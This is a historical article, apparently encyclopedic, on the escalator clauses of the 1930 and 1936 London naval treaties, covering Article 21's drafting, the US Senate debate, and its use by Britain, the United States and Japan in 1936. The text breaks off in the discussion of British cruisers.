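# Escalator clauses in the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936

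## Naval limits before 1930 and the problem of states outside them

An escalator clause is a provision in an arms treaty that lets the parties exceed its limits when a state outside those limits builds beyond them. The London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 contained several such clauses, of different designs. In 1936 governments used the 1930 treaty's clause to keep old ships that were due for scrapping. In April 1937 the 1936 treaty's limit on battleship guns rose from 14 to 16 inches under the treaty's own terms, and a protocol of 30 June 1938 raised its limit on battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Proposals to cap the computing power used to train AI models raise the same question of what participants may do about a country that stays out.

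The Washington Treaty of 1922, on which both London treaties built, already faced the problem of states outside its limits. At the end of the First World War the three largest navies were those of Britain, the United States and Japan. The American programme of 1916 provided for ten battleships and six battlecruisers, and according to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), the navy's senior board argued in 1919 that it could be doubled. Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) reports that Japanese naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. Britain and Japan could not afford a race, and the American public did not want to pay for one. Delegates met at Washington in November 1921, and on 6 February 1922 the three powers, with France and Italy, signed a treaty that was to run at least until the end of 1936.

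### What the treaty limited and what it left free

The Washington Treaty capped total tonnage for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships) and for aircraft carriers. The figures below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
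| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals put the three largest navies in a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy at 1.67 each, though some histories print 1.75. These totals were ceilings for future fleets. The treaty also listed by name the ships each navy could keep for the time being, and the British list came to 558,950 tons after a first round of building and scrapping, against 525,850 for the United States. American naval officers complained, with some reason, that this was not yet parity.

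A quantitative limit caps how much navy a country may have, such as Japan's 315,000 tons, which was enough for nine battleships of the largest permitted size. A qualitative limit restricts the individual ship. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre (the diameter of the bore), so a new Japanese battleship of 40,000 tons would have broken the treaty even if Japan had tonnage to spare.

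Battleships had grown from around 10,000 tons, before the British *Dreadnought* set off the pre-war race, to the 41,200 tons of the *Hood*, which the Royal Navy completed in 1920. Hall attributes this growth to a single motive, the wish for a ship stronger than the opponent's and able to withstand its guns, and he thinks the competition could not end while any power insisted on having larger ships than the others. On that view, one very large battleship built by an outside state is enough to undermine a qualitative limit, while a quantitative limit can survive an outside ship or two before anyone needs to renegotiate it.

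All these limits were measured in standard displacement, the weight of a ship complete and ready for sea, with crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water aboard, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A battleship of 35,000 tons standard displacement was therefore considerably heavier when it left harbour. The rule suited navies that had to cross oceans, since fuel did not count towards the limit, although the weight of the larger hull needed to hold it did.

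Capital ships and carriers also became over-age twenty years after completion, and their owners could then replace them. A battleship completed at the end of 1914 was due for replacement at the end of 1934, and since the treaty allowed work on a successor to start after seventeen years, the new keel could be laid at the end of 1931. The ten-year ban on laying down capital ships, which had exceptions for two British ships and some French and Italian tonnage, ended at about the same time. Once the successor was complete, the owner had six months to make the old ship unfit for war and eighteen months to dispose of it by sinking it, breaking it up or turning it into a target. Without such a rule a tonnage cap would mean little, because a navy could build new ships and keep the old ones.

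The treaty did not limit how many ships a navy could build in the categories below the capital ship and the carrier. It required only that these ships not exceed 10,000 tons and that those laid down from then on carry guns no larger than 8 inches. Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet and patrolled or raided trade routes. Destroyers screened larger ships against torpedo attack and escorted convoys. Submarines had proved in the war to be chiefly a weapon against merchant shipping.

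Navies soon built up to the Washington treaty's 10,000-ton limit, above all in cruisers. Most cruisers at the end of the war displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. In 1923 the British naval staff recommended seventeen ships of 10,000 tons, and the American board then asked for sixteen. How far the treaty caused this is debatable. Britain had laid down a 9,750-ton cruiser in 1917, and Fanning found that American officers were planning 10,000-ton ships in 1920, before the Washington conference. Navies already wanted large cruisers, and the limit probably fixed the size they all built to.

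### Britain, the continental navies and the Pacific

France and Italy were minor naval powers compared with Britain, the United States and Japan, and at first sight their shipbuilding should not have complicated a bargain over the Pacific. For decades after 1889, British governments had wanted a navy equal to any two others combined. Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, describes the replacement of this two-power standard with a one-power standard, under which the Royal Navy had only to match the strongest foreign fleet, so equality with the Americans was enough. Hall dates the real end of the two-power standard to 1909, when the Admiralty, the British navy department, saw that it could not outbuild Germany and the United States together.

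The British fleet was needed both at home and in the Far East. An alliance with Japan had spared Britain from competing in Far Eastern waters since 1902, but at Washington a looser four-power pact replaced it. If Britain now sent a battle fleet equal to Japan's 315,000 tons to the Pacific, it would have 210,000 tons left at home, enough to cover France or Italy alone with 35,000 tons to spare, but not both together.

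If France had built two 35,000-ton battleships above its allowance, the margin would have covered one, and Britain would have needed another 35,000 tons in Europe to match the other. Under the 5:5:3 ratio, however, three of every five tons Britain added would have gone to offset the matching Japanese increase, so Britain would have had to add 87,500 tons. The American total would have risen by the same amount and the Japanese by 52,500 tons. This is a rough calculation that assumes Britain wanted to match Japan and one continental navy ton for ton, and in 1919 the British Cabinet had thought a European war unlikely for five to ten years. But the treaty was to last for nearly fifteen years, and the calculation shows why French shipbuilding could matter to an agreement between the United States and Japan.

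Something similar had happened at Washington with smaller ships. The Americans wanted to extend the ratio to every category. The French insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and the British replied that they could not then limit cruisers and destroyers, their main defence against submarines. According to Fanning, only an American guarantee of French security might have changed France's position, and the United States refused to give one. The dispute between Britain and France therefore left the United States and Japan without a limit on total cruiser tonnage too.

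Cruisers and destroyers were harder to cap than battleships for another reason. A battle fleet exists to deter or fight another battle fleet, so rough equality will do. But a single raider on a trade route may tie down many ships hunting it, so the number a country needs depends on the length of its routes, the traffic on them, its bases and its colonies. Hall compares interwar attempts to calculate that number to asking how long a piece of string is. In April 1927 the British naval staff nevertheless arrived at 70 cruisers, with 25 for the fleet (five for every three capital ships) and 45 for trade. The staff called the trade requirement "absolute and not relative", meaning that no cut in the American or Japanese navies would reduce it.

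France and Italy had signed the Washington treaty of 1922, but most of the world's navies belonged to non-parties. A non-party, or holdout, is a state that has not accepted a treaty's limits. Germany was under separate restrictions from the peace settlement of 1919, which allowed it no ship above 10,000 tons, while Soviet Russia was under no restrictions. The Washington powers dealt with non-parties mainly by limiting what their own shipyards could build for them. No party could build a foreign navy a warship larger or more heavily armed than the treaty allowed the parties themselves, and no party could sell or give a warship to a foreign fleet. These rules limited countries that bought their warships abroad, but not those that could build their own.

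The League of Nations tried to extend naval limits to states that had not signed the Washington treaty. In 1923 a British minister told the Commons that a coming conference would consider applying the Washington principles to League members that had not signed (Hansard, 1923). Naval experts met in Rome in February 1924 and reviewed the positions of ten states outside the treaty, among them Russia, Spain, Chile and Sweden, as TIME reported. *Naval Conference* (1924), a cable in the Hawera & Normanby Star, reported that the Spanish delegate left because he could not get support for 105,000 tons in place of 83,000. The Russian delegate claimed 400,000 tons, more than Japan's entire allowance of capital ships. The meeting did not lead to a treaty.

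### Article XXI

The Washington Treaty had its own safeguard for a party that judged its limits had become unsafe. Under Article XXI, if a party's needs in naval defence were, "in the opinion of that Power", "materially affected by any change of circumstances", it could require the others to meet in conference to reconsider the treaty. The trigger (the event or judgement that opens the way past a limit) was very loose. The government invoking it did not have to prove its case or point to an event on a set list, and a large building programme by a non-party would surely have counted.

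The conference could change the treaty only by mutual agreement, so any one of the other four powers could block an amendment and keep the limits in place. A separate paragraph required the United States to arrange a conference on technical and scientific developments once the treaty had been in force for eight years, which meant 1931. Neither conference gave a power the right to build beyond the limits.

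The treaty had two other ways out, both drastic. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations while the fighting lasted, if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. A party could also give two years' notice of termination, but the notice could not take effect before the end of 1936, and it ended the treaty for everybody. A party could therefore ask for a meeting that might settle nothing, or end the whole agreement, but it could not build somewhat more in response to a state outside the treaty while the rest of the treaty stayed in force. The escalator clause of 1930 was to allow this.

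The British had a similar idea in 1927, three years before the London treaty. That February, President Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference on smaller ships. France declined, partly because it feared having to accept parity with Italy in those classes as well, and Italy followed. The Admiralty, which had considered both countries' presence indispensable, agreed to go ahead without them. But in May William Bridgeman, the minister at its head, told the government's defence committee that any scheme would need a clause for revising it if France and Italy built up their fleets. Szudarek took this from the British archives. When the British proposed smaller battleships at the conference, the American delegates objected to settling the matter without France and Italy.

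The conference of the remaining three powers opened at Geneva on 20 June 1927 and broke up on 4 August without agreement. Britain claimed 70 cruisers totalling about 600,000 tons, while the Americans wanted parity at no more than 300,000 tons, and neither side would compromise enough. The numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines remained unlimited until the powers met again in London in 1930.

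## The 1930 clause: what Article 21 said and why it was written

The five Washington powers met in London in January 1930 to try again to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, chaired the conference, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, led the American delegation. When it closed on 22 April, Britain, the United States and Japan had agreed on limits for all three types of ship, but France and Italy had not. Part III of the treaty set these limits and bound only the three countries that had agreed to them. Article 21 allowed any of the three to exceed the limits in response to warship building by a state not bound by Part III. Contemporaries called it the safeguarding clause, and historians usually call it the escalator clause.

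### Why France and Italy stayed out

France brought a programme to London that would have given it a navy of 725,000 tons by 1936. French ministers were ready to cut it in return for a promise of military help, preferably a mutual assistance pact among the Mediterranean powers. MacDonald refused, since British opinion was turning against further commitments on the Continent. Stimson was willing to discuss a pact that only obliged governments to consult one another, but not in exchange for French reductions, because he feared the French would later read it as a promise to fight. According to Hall, President Hoover told a British diplomat that Americans would rather spend $500 million matching a British fleet enlarged to meet French building than guarantee French security.

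Italy demanded parity with France at whatever level France chose and declined to name a figure of its own. The French replied that they could not cut their programme without knowing what Italy would build. On 9 April they were still asking for a margin of at least 240,000 tons over Italy. Even if Italy had settled for 400,000 tons, that margin would have given France 640,000, which Britain thought too many. The next day Dino Grandi, the Italian foreign minister, wrote that Italy would promise not to build beyond parity with France but could go no further. Stimson had reported in a March telegram, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1930, Volume I*, that each government wanted the other to concede a principle in writing and that neither could win.

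Britain had given up the two-power standard worldwide, but Hall found that British policy still applied it in Europe, which in practice meant a navy equal to the French and Italian navies together. French submarines worried the British most. In March Britain offered France 66,000 tons of submarines, the amount France would have left in 1936 if it stopped building at once. The French navy minister answered that this figure was not even within the range for negotiation. France kept more than 80,000 tons of submarines throughout the treaty, while the three powers in Part III limited themselves to 52,700 tons each.

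American officials doubted that France would carry out its building programme. Joseph Cotton, the acting secretary of state, thought it improbable that France would build 725,000 tons. William Borah, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, did not care how many ships France had the right to build because he expected it not to build them. A clause that operated only if an outside power actually built ships suited both the Americans and the British. Britain would have no reason to use it if the Americans were right about France, and would not be held below its European standard if they were wrong.

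### From a conference to a notice

Some people had seen the need for such a clause before 1930. In March 1927 Frank Kellogg, then the American secretary of state, wrote to the navy secretary that Britain's strength in cruisers and destroyers would always depend to some extent on the French and Italian navies. Hall cites this letter in tracing the origin of Article 21, but in the sentence he quotes, Kellogg only concedes the problem. Bridgeman came closer to a remedy that May, when he asked for a revision clause.

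On 3 March 1930 Stimson sent Washington a draft treaty for all five powers. He had shown it to MacDonald and to André Tardieu, the French premier, and thought they were inclined to favour it. One article copied the conference procedure of the Washington Treaty's Article XXI. Under the next article, if the conference failed, the power that had called it could give six months' notice of exactly how it meant to alter its programme, and could then go ahead. Once they received the notice, the other four would be free of their own obligations.

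Under this draft, a British government that wanted more destroyers would have had to call a conference and, if it failed, wait six months. Its notice would also have released the other powers from every limit. Stimson warned in the same telegram that, if France persisted, MacDonald might be unable to win approval for even a three-power treaty with a clause like Washington's Article XXI. He added that public opinion might force MacDonald to demand a much larger building programme or to stay free of limits altogether.

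Washington accepted the draft in principle the next day. Cotton asked only for wording that confined the conference to building programmes, so that nobody could mistake it for a political alliance. He also suggested a different trigger, under which Britain would be free to act if the combined fleets of any two other powers, excluding the United States and Japan, exceeded the British fleet or threatened to exceed it. This would have tied the exception to fleet sizes that outsiders could check, although deciding when a fleet "threatened" to exceed another would still have required judgment. Cotton thought it unnecessary to write the condition this way, and the final clause contained no threshold.

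The legal advisers of the British, American and Japanese delegations began drafting a three-power treaty at the end of March. On 31 March Cotton suggested including provisions to protect the British "in case of antagonistic naval building", and predicted that world opinion would probably halt any country that upset the settlement. Over lunch on 5 April, Stimson urged MacDonald to start from the tonnages associated with his October 1929 meeting with Hoover at Rapidan, even if Britain soon had to add to them, particularly in destroyers to meet French submarines. MacDonald agreed to start there, but feared that the French programme, if it continued, would force a change within two years.

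In the last days of the negotiations the British also proposed a four-power agreement in which an escalator clause would protect France against Italian building. The French still offered no figure apart from their margin over Italy, and the proposal went no further. On 10 April the three powers settled their remaining differences, and a drafting committee under Dwight Morrow, an American delegate, finished the text, working almost without pause through Easter. The clause the delegates signed on 22 April no longer included the conference or the six months' wait.

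### What Part III limited

France and Italy signed the rest of the treaty, including rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships and a halt to new battleships until the end of 1936, with an exception for some French and Italian tonnage. Under Article 24, Part III, which limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, applied only to the other three, who could later agree with France and Italy on terms for bringing them in. Article 16 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* sets the limits below, in tons of standard displacement. The totals in the last row are sums of the other rows.

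| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

The treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers at eighteen for the United States, fifteen for the British Commonwealth and twelve for Japan. British and American cruiser tonnages differed because the Americans wanted more ships with 8-inch guns and the British wanted more cruisers overall. The United States could replace each of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers, which would have brought its cruiser fleet to the British total of 339,000 tons.

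All these figures applied to completed ships on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired, and a navy over its limit had to dispose of the excess gradually before then. The age rules set when a navy could replace a ship. Destroyers dating from before 1921 became over-age after twelve years, and later ones after sixteen. Submarines became over-age after thirteen years, and larger cruisers after sixteen or twenty, depending on when work on them began. Many wartime ships would therefore become over-age before 1936.

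### How Article 21 worked

The trigger was "new construction of any Power other than those who have joined in Part III". This covered France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and every other state outside Part III. It did not cover a new alliance between two outsiders, a political crisis, or building by one of the three Part III powers. The treaty did not specify how much construction was enough, or whether an announced programme counted before work on the ships began.

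The outsider's construction had to affect the party's security needs in the kinds of ship that Part III limited, but the outsider's ships could be of a different kind. Britain could therefore answer French submarines with destroyers, the case MacDonald and Stimson had discussed. A rule that allowed a response only in the outsider's category would have been useless against submarines, since they were a poor defence against each other and Britain would have liked to abolish them.

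Each party decided for itself whether the construction had "materially affected" its security, and did not need anyone else's agreement. To use the clause, it had to notify the other two parties of the increase it required, naming the categories and tonnages and giving its reasons. It did not have to supply evidence about the outsider's shipyards.

The party was then entitled to make the increase without a waiting period or a vote, and the only limit on its size was the figure the party had chosen for its notice. All the other limits in Part III stayed in force, whereas Stimson's March draft would have released the other powers from the whole treaty.

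Once one party had given notice, the other two were entitled to a "proportionate increase in the category or categories specified", without having to show that the outsider threatened them as well. Article 21 did not define "proportionate", but the natural reading is that the ratios in Article 16 would carry over. On that reading, if Britain had added 30,000 tons of destroyers, the United States could have added 30,000 and Japan 21,100. In light cruisers, where Britain had the largest allowance, an extra 20,000 British tons would have allowed the United States about 14,900 and Japan about 10,450. This would have widened Britain's lead in tonnage while keeping the ratio constant.

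Finally, the other parties were to "promptly advise with each other through diplomatic channels" about the situation, but by then the first party already had the right to build. These talks might lead to an appeal for restraint or a general renegotiation, but they could not suspend the increase.

Article XXI of the Washington treaty had offered only a conference, though on almost any grounds. The 1930 clause covered a single kind of event but let the aggrieved power act on its own judgement. Four days after the signing, The Spectator (1930), a British weekly, noted that diplomatic consultation had replaced the conference. It described the new right as one to increase naval strength "indefinitely", which was correct as far as the text went.

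### The case for and against it in the Senate

Stimson defended the clause before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 13 May, in answer to questions from Borah. The Press Association's *London Naval Treaty* (1930), a cabled report of the hearing, quotes him as preferring this method "because it places building on the conscience of the Power concerned". A government would have to say publicly that its security was in danger, and he thought public opinion would prevent any nation from doing so lightly. He believed the British Labour government would feel "regret and mortification" at having to build under the clause.

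On this account, the duty to give reasons discouraged governments from invoking Article 21, as a required conference or proof of threat might have done. How strongly it discouraged them depended on who was in office. MacDonald's government had staked its reputation on disarmament, but a later one might face a public that wanted more ships and would welcome a notice under the article.

Americans who had at first disliked the clause also made an argument for it. The Spectator reported their reasoning that if the treaty stopped Britain from building against a European threat, the United States might be morally bound to come to Britain's aid, and that it was better to let Britain build more ships. On the day of the signing, MacDonald said there was very little danger of anyone invoking the clause, though seventeen days earlier he had told Stimson that the French programme might force a change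 within two years.

The first American complaint had been that the clause undermined parity with Britain, which was the main thing the United States hoped to gain from the treaty. The right to a proportionate increase answered this complaint only if the United States used it. According to Hoover's *Message Regarding London Naval Treaty* (1930), the United States had 809,000 tons of battleships, carriers and cruisers built and building at the start of 1930, against 1,088,000 for Britain. Under the treaty the American figure would rise to 911,000 by January 1937 and the British would fall to 948,000. Parity thus required the Americans to build and the British to scrap, and any British use of Article 21 would have raised the tonnage that Congress had to fund. Hoover's message, which urged the Senate to ratify, did not mention the clause.

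Congress had neglected naval building for much of the 1920s, and some senators expected it to do so again. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (1966) describes how Senator David Walsh tried to attach a statement that the United States intended to build all the tonnage the treaty allowed. The Senate defeated the proposal overwhelmingly.

The wording of Article 21 caused a separate dispute over whether the United States could reply with heavy cruisers if Britain added light ones. Charles Adams, the navy secretary, thought it could. Admiral William Pratt, who commanded the fleet, and Senator David Reed thought it could not. All three had been involved in negotiating the treaty in London, Adams and Reed as delegates and Pratt as an adviser to the delegation.

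Both readings had some support. Article 15 described cruisers as one category with two sub-categories, which favoured Adams, since Article 21 referred only to categories. But the word "category" had already caused trouble in Article 19, on replacing old ships, and in May and June the three governments exchanged notes agreeing that there it meant "category or sub-category". If it meant the same in Article 21, Pratt and Reed were right, but the notes did not cover that article.

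The question mattered because the navy's General Board had wanted 21 heavy cruisers and the treaty allowed 18. The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), a digest of testimony to the Naval Affairs Committee, records that several admirals regarded light cruisers as a poor substitute for a country with few overseas bases. Four of the witnesses it lists, including Adams and Pratt, said the treaty would give the United States parity with Britain by the end of 1936. Nine admirals said it would not, and extra light cruisers would not have satisfied them.

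Senators George Moses and Hiram Bingham proposed to settle the matter with a reservation that the United States could make its proportionate increase in any category it wished. This went further than Adams had, since it would have let the United States respond to a British increase in destroyers by building heavy cruisers. Andrade thinks that this and similar reservations would have invalidated the treaty, and that their sponsors probably intended this. The Senate did not adopt the Moses-Bingham reservation.

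Opponents also demanded the confidential papers of the negotiations. Hoover let senators read them privately but would not publish them, and when the regular session ended on 3 July he recalled the Senate for a special session on the treaty alone. On 21 July it approved ratification by 58 votes to 9. The treaty had taken 53 days of committee hearings and 70 hours of debate, compared with 17 days of hearings and 8 hours of debate for the Washington Treaty.

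The Senate added only an understanding, proposed by George Norris, that no secret agreements modified the treaty. When the United States deposited its ratification in October, it also declared that, apart from the notes on Article 19, the parties had no agreement on how to interpret any provision. This left the argument between Adams and Reed unresolved. Governments invoked the clause in 1936, although Andrade writes that nobody ever did and therefore considers the argument of no practical importance.

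### Britain and Japan

In Britain, the critics objected to having fixed limits at all. Lord Carson, a former head of the Admiralty, complained in the House of Lords that the treaty took away the country's mastery of the seas, and Winston Churchill told the Commons that it meant formally accepting an inferior status. Most Conservatives knew that they had sought a similar treaty in 1927, and the Commons let it through without a recorded vote.

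The quarrel in Japan was more serious. Naval leaders wanted 70 per cent of American strength, above all in heavy cruisers. The treaty gave Japan 69.8 per cent of the American tonnage across the four categories, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. As a concession, the Americans agreed to spread out their last three heavy cruisers so that no more than fifteen would be in service against Japan's twelve when the powers next met in 1935. Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, still opposed the terms. Because Article 21 allowed only proportionate increases, invoking it would not have improved Japan's ratio unless construction by a power not bound by the limits gave Japan grounds for an increase that the United States and Britain chose not to match.

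The Japanese dispute was over whether the cabinet could decide the size of the navy without the naval staff's consent. Prime Minister Hamaguchi's cabinet argued that it could, because fleet size was a political and budgetary matter. Kato argued that the staff advised the Emperor directly on fleet size, and he resigned on 10 June. Many members of the Privy Council, which had to consider the treaty before the Emperor could ratify it, sympathised with him. The treaty's supporters won over some opponents by promising to expand the fleet once the treaty expired, and the Emperor ratified it on 2 October. Part III came into force for the three powers on 1 January 1931.

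## 1931 to 1936: the clause as a threat, then in use

Nobody gave notice under Article 21 during the first five and a half years of Part III, but the clause had some value to Britain as a threat against further building by France and Italy.

### The bargain of March 1931

British diplomats had been carrying proposals between Paris and Rome since November 1930. In February 1931 the Foreign Office sent Robert Craigie, its naval negotiator, to Paris. *The Ambassador in France (Edge) to the Secretary of State*, an American dispatch from that month, reports that London thought France and Italy were only three or four thousand tons and one 8,000-ton cruiser apart. The French disagreed, complaining that Italy was still demanding parity without using the word, and that by 1936 the proposed terms would leave France with 100,000 tons of obsolete ships against 8,000 for Italy.

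While Craigie was negotiating, a Paris newspaper quoted State Department officials who did not expect French and Italian competition to force Britain to use the safeguarding clause. Lord Tyrrell, the British ambassador in Paris, suggested several options in case the talks failed, including a return to the idea of a four-power treaty with an escalator clause to protect France.

The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 1 March, summarised in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Franco-Italian Naval Accord* (1931). France and Italy could each complete two battleships of 23,333 tons by the end of 1936, and would stop building heavy cruisers after finishing their 1930 programmes. Annual construction would fall to about 22,000 tons each, from the 40,000 they had been considering. France could keep its existing 81,989 tons of submarines and would build new ones only as replacements or to finish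 the 1930 programme. Britain still thought the submarine tonnage too high, but promised not to use the escalator clause before the general disarmament conference due in 1932.

The clause had thus given Britain something to trade. The threat's effect on France is less clear, since France gave up none of its existing submarine tonnage and Tyrrell thought all the naval powers were anxious to cut their budgets anyway. The Americans welcomed the result. Stimson said the agreement would make it unnecessary to resort to the clause, according to *Naval Treaty*, a newspaper cable of 4 March on Papers Past.

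The French submarine figure also caused some worry about the Pacific. The Spectator's *France and Italy*, published that month, pointed out that many Japanese thought their government had accepted a submarine limit too easily, and that Japan too could give notice under the treaty. The article treated this as unlikely, but in December 1936 Japan did use the clause to keep submarines.

The agreement broke down over the obsolete ships. The March text was unclear about when France could replace tonnage that would be over-age at the end of 1936, and the negotiators had played down the question. When the drafting committee reached it, the French and the Italians found that they had understood the terms differently. Papers Past's *Naval Pact in Danger*, a cable of 6 April, put the difference at about 70,000 tons. France offered a compromise on 20 April, which the British and Italian governments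 rejected. The two sides were still exchanging memoranda after August, but they never completed the agreement.

Britain's promise had been part of that bargain, so when the bargain failed Britain was free to use the clause, but it did not do so for another five years. On 11 March 1935 Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister that June, told the Commons that states outside the agreement had built many submarines and light cruisers, "ample tonnage to enable us, had we so desired, to invoke the Article" (Hansard, 1935). He said Britain had held back in the hope of steadying foreign programmes, but its example had failed.

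Baldwin's account naturally flatters his own government, but by that account the conditions for using the clause had been met and the limits had not changed. Whether a country uses a discretionary clause therefore shows little about whether the conditions for using it exist. Britain also had a practical reason to wait, since the limits would affect a navy with many old ships most at the end of 1936, when it had to scrap the last of the surplus.

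### Britain asks for agreement, then gives notice

Britain invoked the clause in July and December 1936, and Japan did so in December, according to summaries in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for that year. Andrade's statement that nobody ever invoked it is therefore wrong. The department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists 25 documents on the subject, dated from 30 April to 30 December 1936.

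The British had decided to use the clause by early February, while the conference on a successor treaty was still sitting in London. Norman Davis (1936) reported in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that Admiral Chatfield, the professional head of the Royal Navy, had told his American counterpart that Britain would invoke the clause to keep 40,000 tons of destroyers it would otherwise have to scrap. Britain planned to maintain 150,000 tons of under-age destroyers and 40,000 tons of over-age ones, and still intended to scrap all its surplus cruisers.

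Most British destroyers dated from the last years of the war, and the navy had ordered few replacements. Hansard (1936) gives the Admiralty's figures for the end of the year. Britain and the Dominions would have 117 completed destroyers within the treaty's 150,000 tons, 43 of them more than twelve years old. Another 40,000 tons meant another 37 ships, all more than twelve years old, which would have brought the total to 154 destroyers, 80 of them over that age. Another 25 were under construction.

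In memoranda of 2 and 6 May, the British government tried to arrange this with the United States and Japan by friendly negotiation. On 21 May Churchill, then a Conservative backbencher, asked Lord Stanley, the junior Admiralty minister, whether it was not enough to notify the other powers. Stanley twice replied that the government would prefer to get agreement. Churchill had already asked who decided such matters. According to Hansard, Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for defence co-ordination, answered that there was no tribunal to rule on whether a party was entitled to use Article 21, and that the treaty left this to "the judgment and good faith of the Governments concerned".

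Cordell Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, a telegram of 4 June, thanked the British for wanting to negotiate but indicated that it would be better to invoke Article 21 formally. In that case, the United States reserved its right to keep a proportionate amount of extra destroyer tonnage. He did not explain why he preferred this, but one likely reason is that Article 21 set out what the other parties could do in reply, whereas a private arrangement would have left this to be negotiated. An agreed exception might also have looked like an amendment, which would have needed the Senate's approval. In 1931 the three powers had taken care that the Franco-Italian agreement would not require a second ratification of the London treaty.

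By late June, according to a question in the Commons, neither the United States nor Japan was inclined to discuss the proposal. On 15 July the Foreign Office handed the American and Japanese ambassadors notes invoking Article 21 for 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers.

The New Zealand Herald's editorial *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) defended the British decision on two grounds. European states outside Part III had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines, and Britain had also had to take emergency measures in the Mediterranean, where Italy's invasion of Ethiopia had brought Britain and Italy close to war. Article 21 was written for cases like the submarine building. It covered only new construction, so the emergency did not qualify, but Britain judged its own case and did not have to separate the two grounds.

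On 14 August the United States announced that it would also exercise its right under Article 21. Its destroyer allowance equalled Britain's, so a proportionate increase came to the same 40,000 tons. The United States took the full amount, "very reluctantly" according to its note. Article 21 allowed the increase even though European submarines in the Mediterranean were no danger to the United States.

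Britain's retention of the destroyers could also have affected Germany. An Anglo-German agreement of June 1935 allowed the German navy to build up to 35 per cent of British strength, and a critic in the Commons had pointed out that any increase in British tonnage would be followed by a German one. If this rule applied to the retained destroyers, the 40,000 tons Britain kept would have allowed Germany another 14,000. Germany was still far below its allowance in 1936, so the extra room would have made no immediate difference.

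### Japan replies with submarines

Japan's destroyer allowance was 105,500 tons against 150,000 for Britain. Its proportionate share of the British increase was therefore:

40,000 × 105,500 ÷ 150,000 = 28,133 tons

The Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936) reported how the Japanese government proposed to use this entitlement, which it rounded to 28,000 tons. Japan did not have enough over-age destroyers to make up the whole amount, so it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. The note contained no legal argument. The total was 26,657 tons, about 1,500 short of the full share, and the British did not understand how the Japanese had calculated the figures. They asked for the Japanese naval attaché to explain them to the Admiralty.

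The lack of old destroyers was probably only part of the explanation. In May a Press Association cable had already suggested that Japan might ask for submarines as compensation. Japan then had 74,000 tons of submarines and was due to reduce this to 52,700 by the end of the year. Keeping an extra 15,598 tons would leave it with about 68,300, so it would have to dispose of less than 6,000 tons instead of more than 21,000.

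Article 21 limited a reply to the categories named in the first notice, and Britain had named only destroyers. On 10 September Washington therefore told Tokyo that Japan had no legal basis for keeping submarines in place of destroyers unless it invoked Article 21 itself. Claude Swanson, the navy secretary, said publicly that Japan's plan would violate the treaty, but that the United States would do nothing until it knew the plan was official.

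Japan was claiming much the same freedom that Senators Moses and Bingham had wanted for the United States in 1930, and the American government rejected the claim. The earlier argument over the word "category" now had a practical consequence, though for destroyers and submarines instead of two kinds of cruiser.

The procedure affected what the other navies could keep. If Japan's extra submarines counted as part of its reply to Britain, no other navy would gain further rights. If Japan invoked the clause separately, Britain and the United States, whose submarine allowances equalled Japan's, could each add 15,598 tons too. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Japanese Navy* (1936), Britain had 36 under-age submarines totalling 44,769 tons and another 13 that were worn out. It therefore had no surplus above its 52,700-ton allowance to save, and a right to match Japan was nearly worthless to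 it. The right was useful to the United States, which had only 24 under-age submarines but another 56 from the war years.

Even so, Robert Bingham reported in a telegram of 7 September (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*) that, according to Craigie, the British government did not find the practical consequences very alarming. The State Department's published summary of the telegram refers to "British alarm at retention of submarine tonnage", which is nearly the opposite of what Bingham wrote.

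American officials' description of the submarines as over-age is also doubtful. By the Poverty Bay Herald's count, Japan would have 59 submarines after keeping the extra tonnage, and 56 of them would be under the treaty's age limit of thirteen years. It would have had to scrap about a dozen of these if it had kept to 52,700 tons. If the newspaper was right, most of the boats Japan saved were still within their normal service life, unlike the British and American destroyers.

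### The five cruisers and the last fortnight of the treaty

By late September the British wanted to keep some old cruisers as well. In February they had intended to scrap everything above their limit of 339,000 tons. But they had also planned to rearm three large cruisers of the *Hawkins* class with smaller guns, which would reclassify them from heavy to light cruisers under the treaty. These three ships would take up 29,600 tons of the light-cruiser allowance, leaving less for smaller ships.

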